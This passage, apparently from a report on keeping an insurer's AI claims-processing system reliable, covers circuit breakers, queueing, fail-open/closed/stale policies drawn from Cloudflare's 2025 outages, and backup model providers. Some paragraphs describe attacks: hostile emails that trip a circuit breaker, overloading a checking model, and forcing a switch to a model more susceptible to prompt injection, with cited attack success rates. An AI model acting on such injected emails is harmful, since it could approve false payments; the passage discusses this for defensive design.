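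*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) recommends a circuit breaker so that an agent doesn't waste tokens on a failing provider. In the earlier example, about 55 claims arrived during a ChatGPT incident of median length. At up to 27 attempts per claim, the insurer could send nearly 1,500 useless requests. The circuit breaker in the table would reduce that to about 85.

The insurer has to decide what the circuit breaker counts as a failure. If it counted incomplete records as well as timeouts and server errors, five hostile emails that each drew an overlong answer could open the breaker and stop the processing of everyone's claims. Counting only timeouts and server errors would prevent this, because an attacker could then open the breaker only by slowing or breaking the provider's service.

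How long a queue should be depends on whether anyone is waiting for an immediate answer. Where clients give up and retry, as in the simulation by Isaacs and colleagues, the queue in front of a model should be short. The insurer's mail queue can be long, since a customer who emails a claim doesn't resend it every 30 seconds. When the model comes back online, random delays keep the waiting claims from all reaching it at once.

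Sending 55 claims to clerks as a fallback would cost about $275, whereas leaving them in the queue for an hour or so would cost almost nothing. Clerks make more sense for urgent claims or for an outage that lasts days.

### Cloudflare's redesign and the three failure policies

Cloudflare's redesign after its November 2025 outage shows how a large company chooses between failing open, closed and stale. A second outage on 5 December 2025 affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it finished the redesign in April 2026.

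When Cloudflare's systems can't read a new configuration, they now keep using the old one where possible ("fail stale"). If no old version is usable, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot-management system, whose oversized file caused the November outage, would first return to its old file. If that file were missing, the system would fail open and let traffic through.

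A component that fails open needs a default value that other programs treat as harmless. In November, Cloudflare's old proxy instead gave every request a bot score of zero, which led websites to block real people. The proxy had in effect failed open, but the websites had failed closed for those people. Cloudflare now plans for a "passable classification" in such cases.

At the insurer, each policy suits a different component:

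- The payment program should fail closed, because a late payment does less harm than a false one.
- The fraud rules can fail stale for a day or so, although yesterday's rules would not include a garage that the insurer blocked this morning.
- A check on spelling in letters to customers could fail open.

The insurer's system can't fail stale by reusing the model's last recommendation, because one customer's result has no bearing on the next customer's claim. The insurer also needs a failure policy for its checking model, because an attacker can overload that model too.

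Cloudflare also limits how far a bad change can spread. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses changes that cause trouble. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive changes first. Gradual releases are slower than the instant updates Cloudflare had used to respond to new attacks, but the company has since concluded that it rarely needs that speed.

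Cloudflare also found circular dependencies. In November, customers without an active session could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Cloudflare's engineers had similar trouble with their own tools. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in a drill in April 2026. An insurer would have the same problem if its staff could read waiting claims only through the assistant that had just failed.

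Cloudflare says that the completed work would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, since a gradual release would have exposed the oversized file while it affected little traffic, but Cloudflare is judging its own past failures. Apart from the drill, it describes everyday operation rather than experiments in which engineers deliberately broke the new system.

### Whether a second provider helps

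Keeping an account with a second model provider is a common recommendation, but its benefit depends first on whether the two providers fail independently. Over the 90 days to early September 2026, ChatGPT was down for 8 hours and Claude for 13. If their failures were unrelated, both would be expected to be down at once for about three minutes over that period. On the morning of 3 September alone, their outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, about as much as unrelated failures would produce in three years. The providers may therefore share some causes of failure, although a single morning is weak evidence.

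Known links between providers are a better guide than such statistics. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an insurer that used one as a backup for the other could have lost both. The insurer can also create a link itself, for example by sending requests to both providers through the same gateway.

The second provider also needs spare capacity when the first one fails. Other customers may switch at the same time, and a rarely used account may have a low limit on tokens per minute. The insurer could check that its limit is high enough by occasionally sending a day's claims through the second provider, but this would not show how the service performs when many other customers switch too.

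Finally, the two models have to behave alike, both on honest claims and under attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested five models without defences, attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that seven models differed substantially in how susceptible they were to attacks on their test website. An attacker could therefore gain by forcing a switch to the second provider. The insurer can remove most of that advantage by letting the second model fill in records but holding every payment until a clerk reviews it or the usual model returns and processes the claim again.
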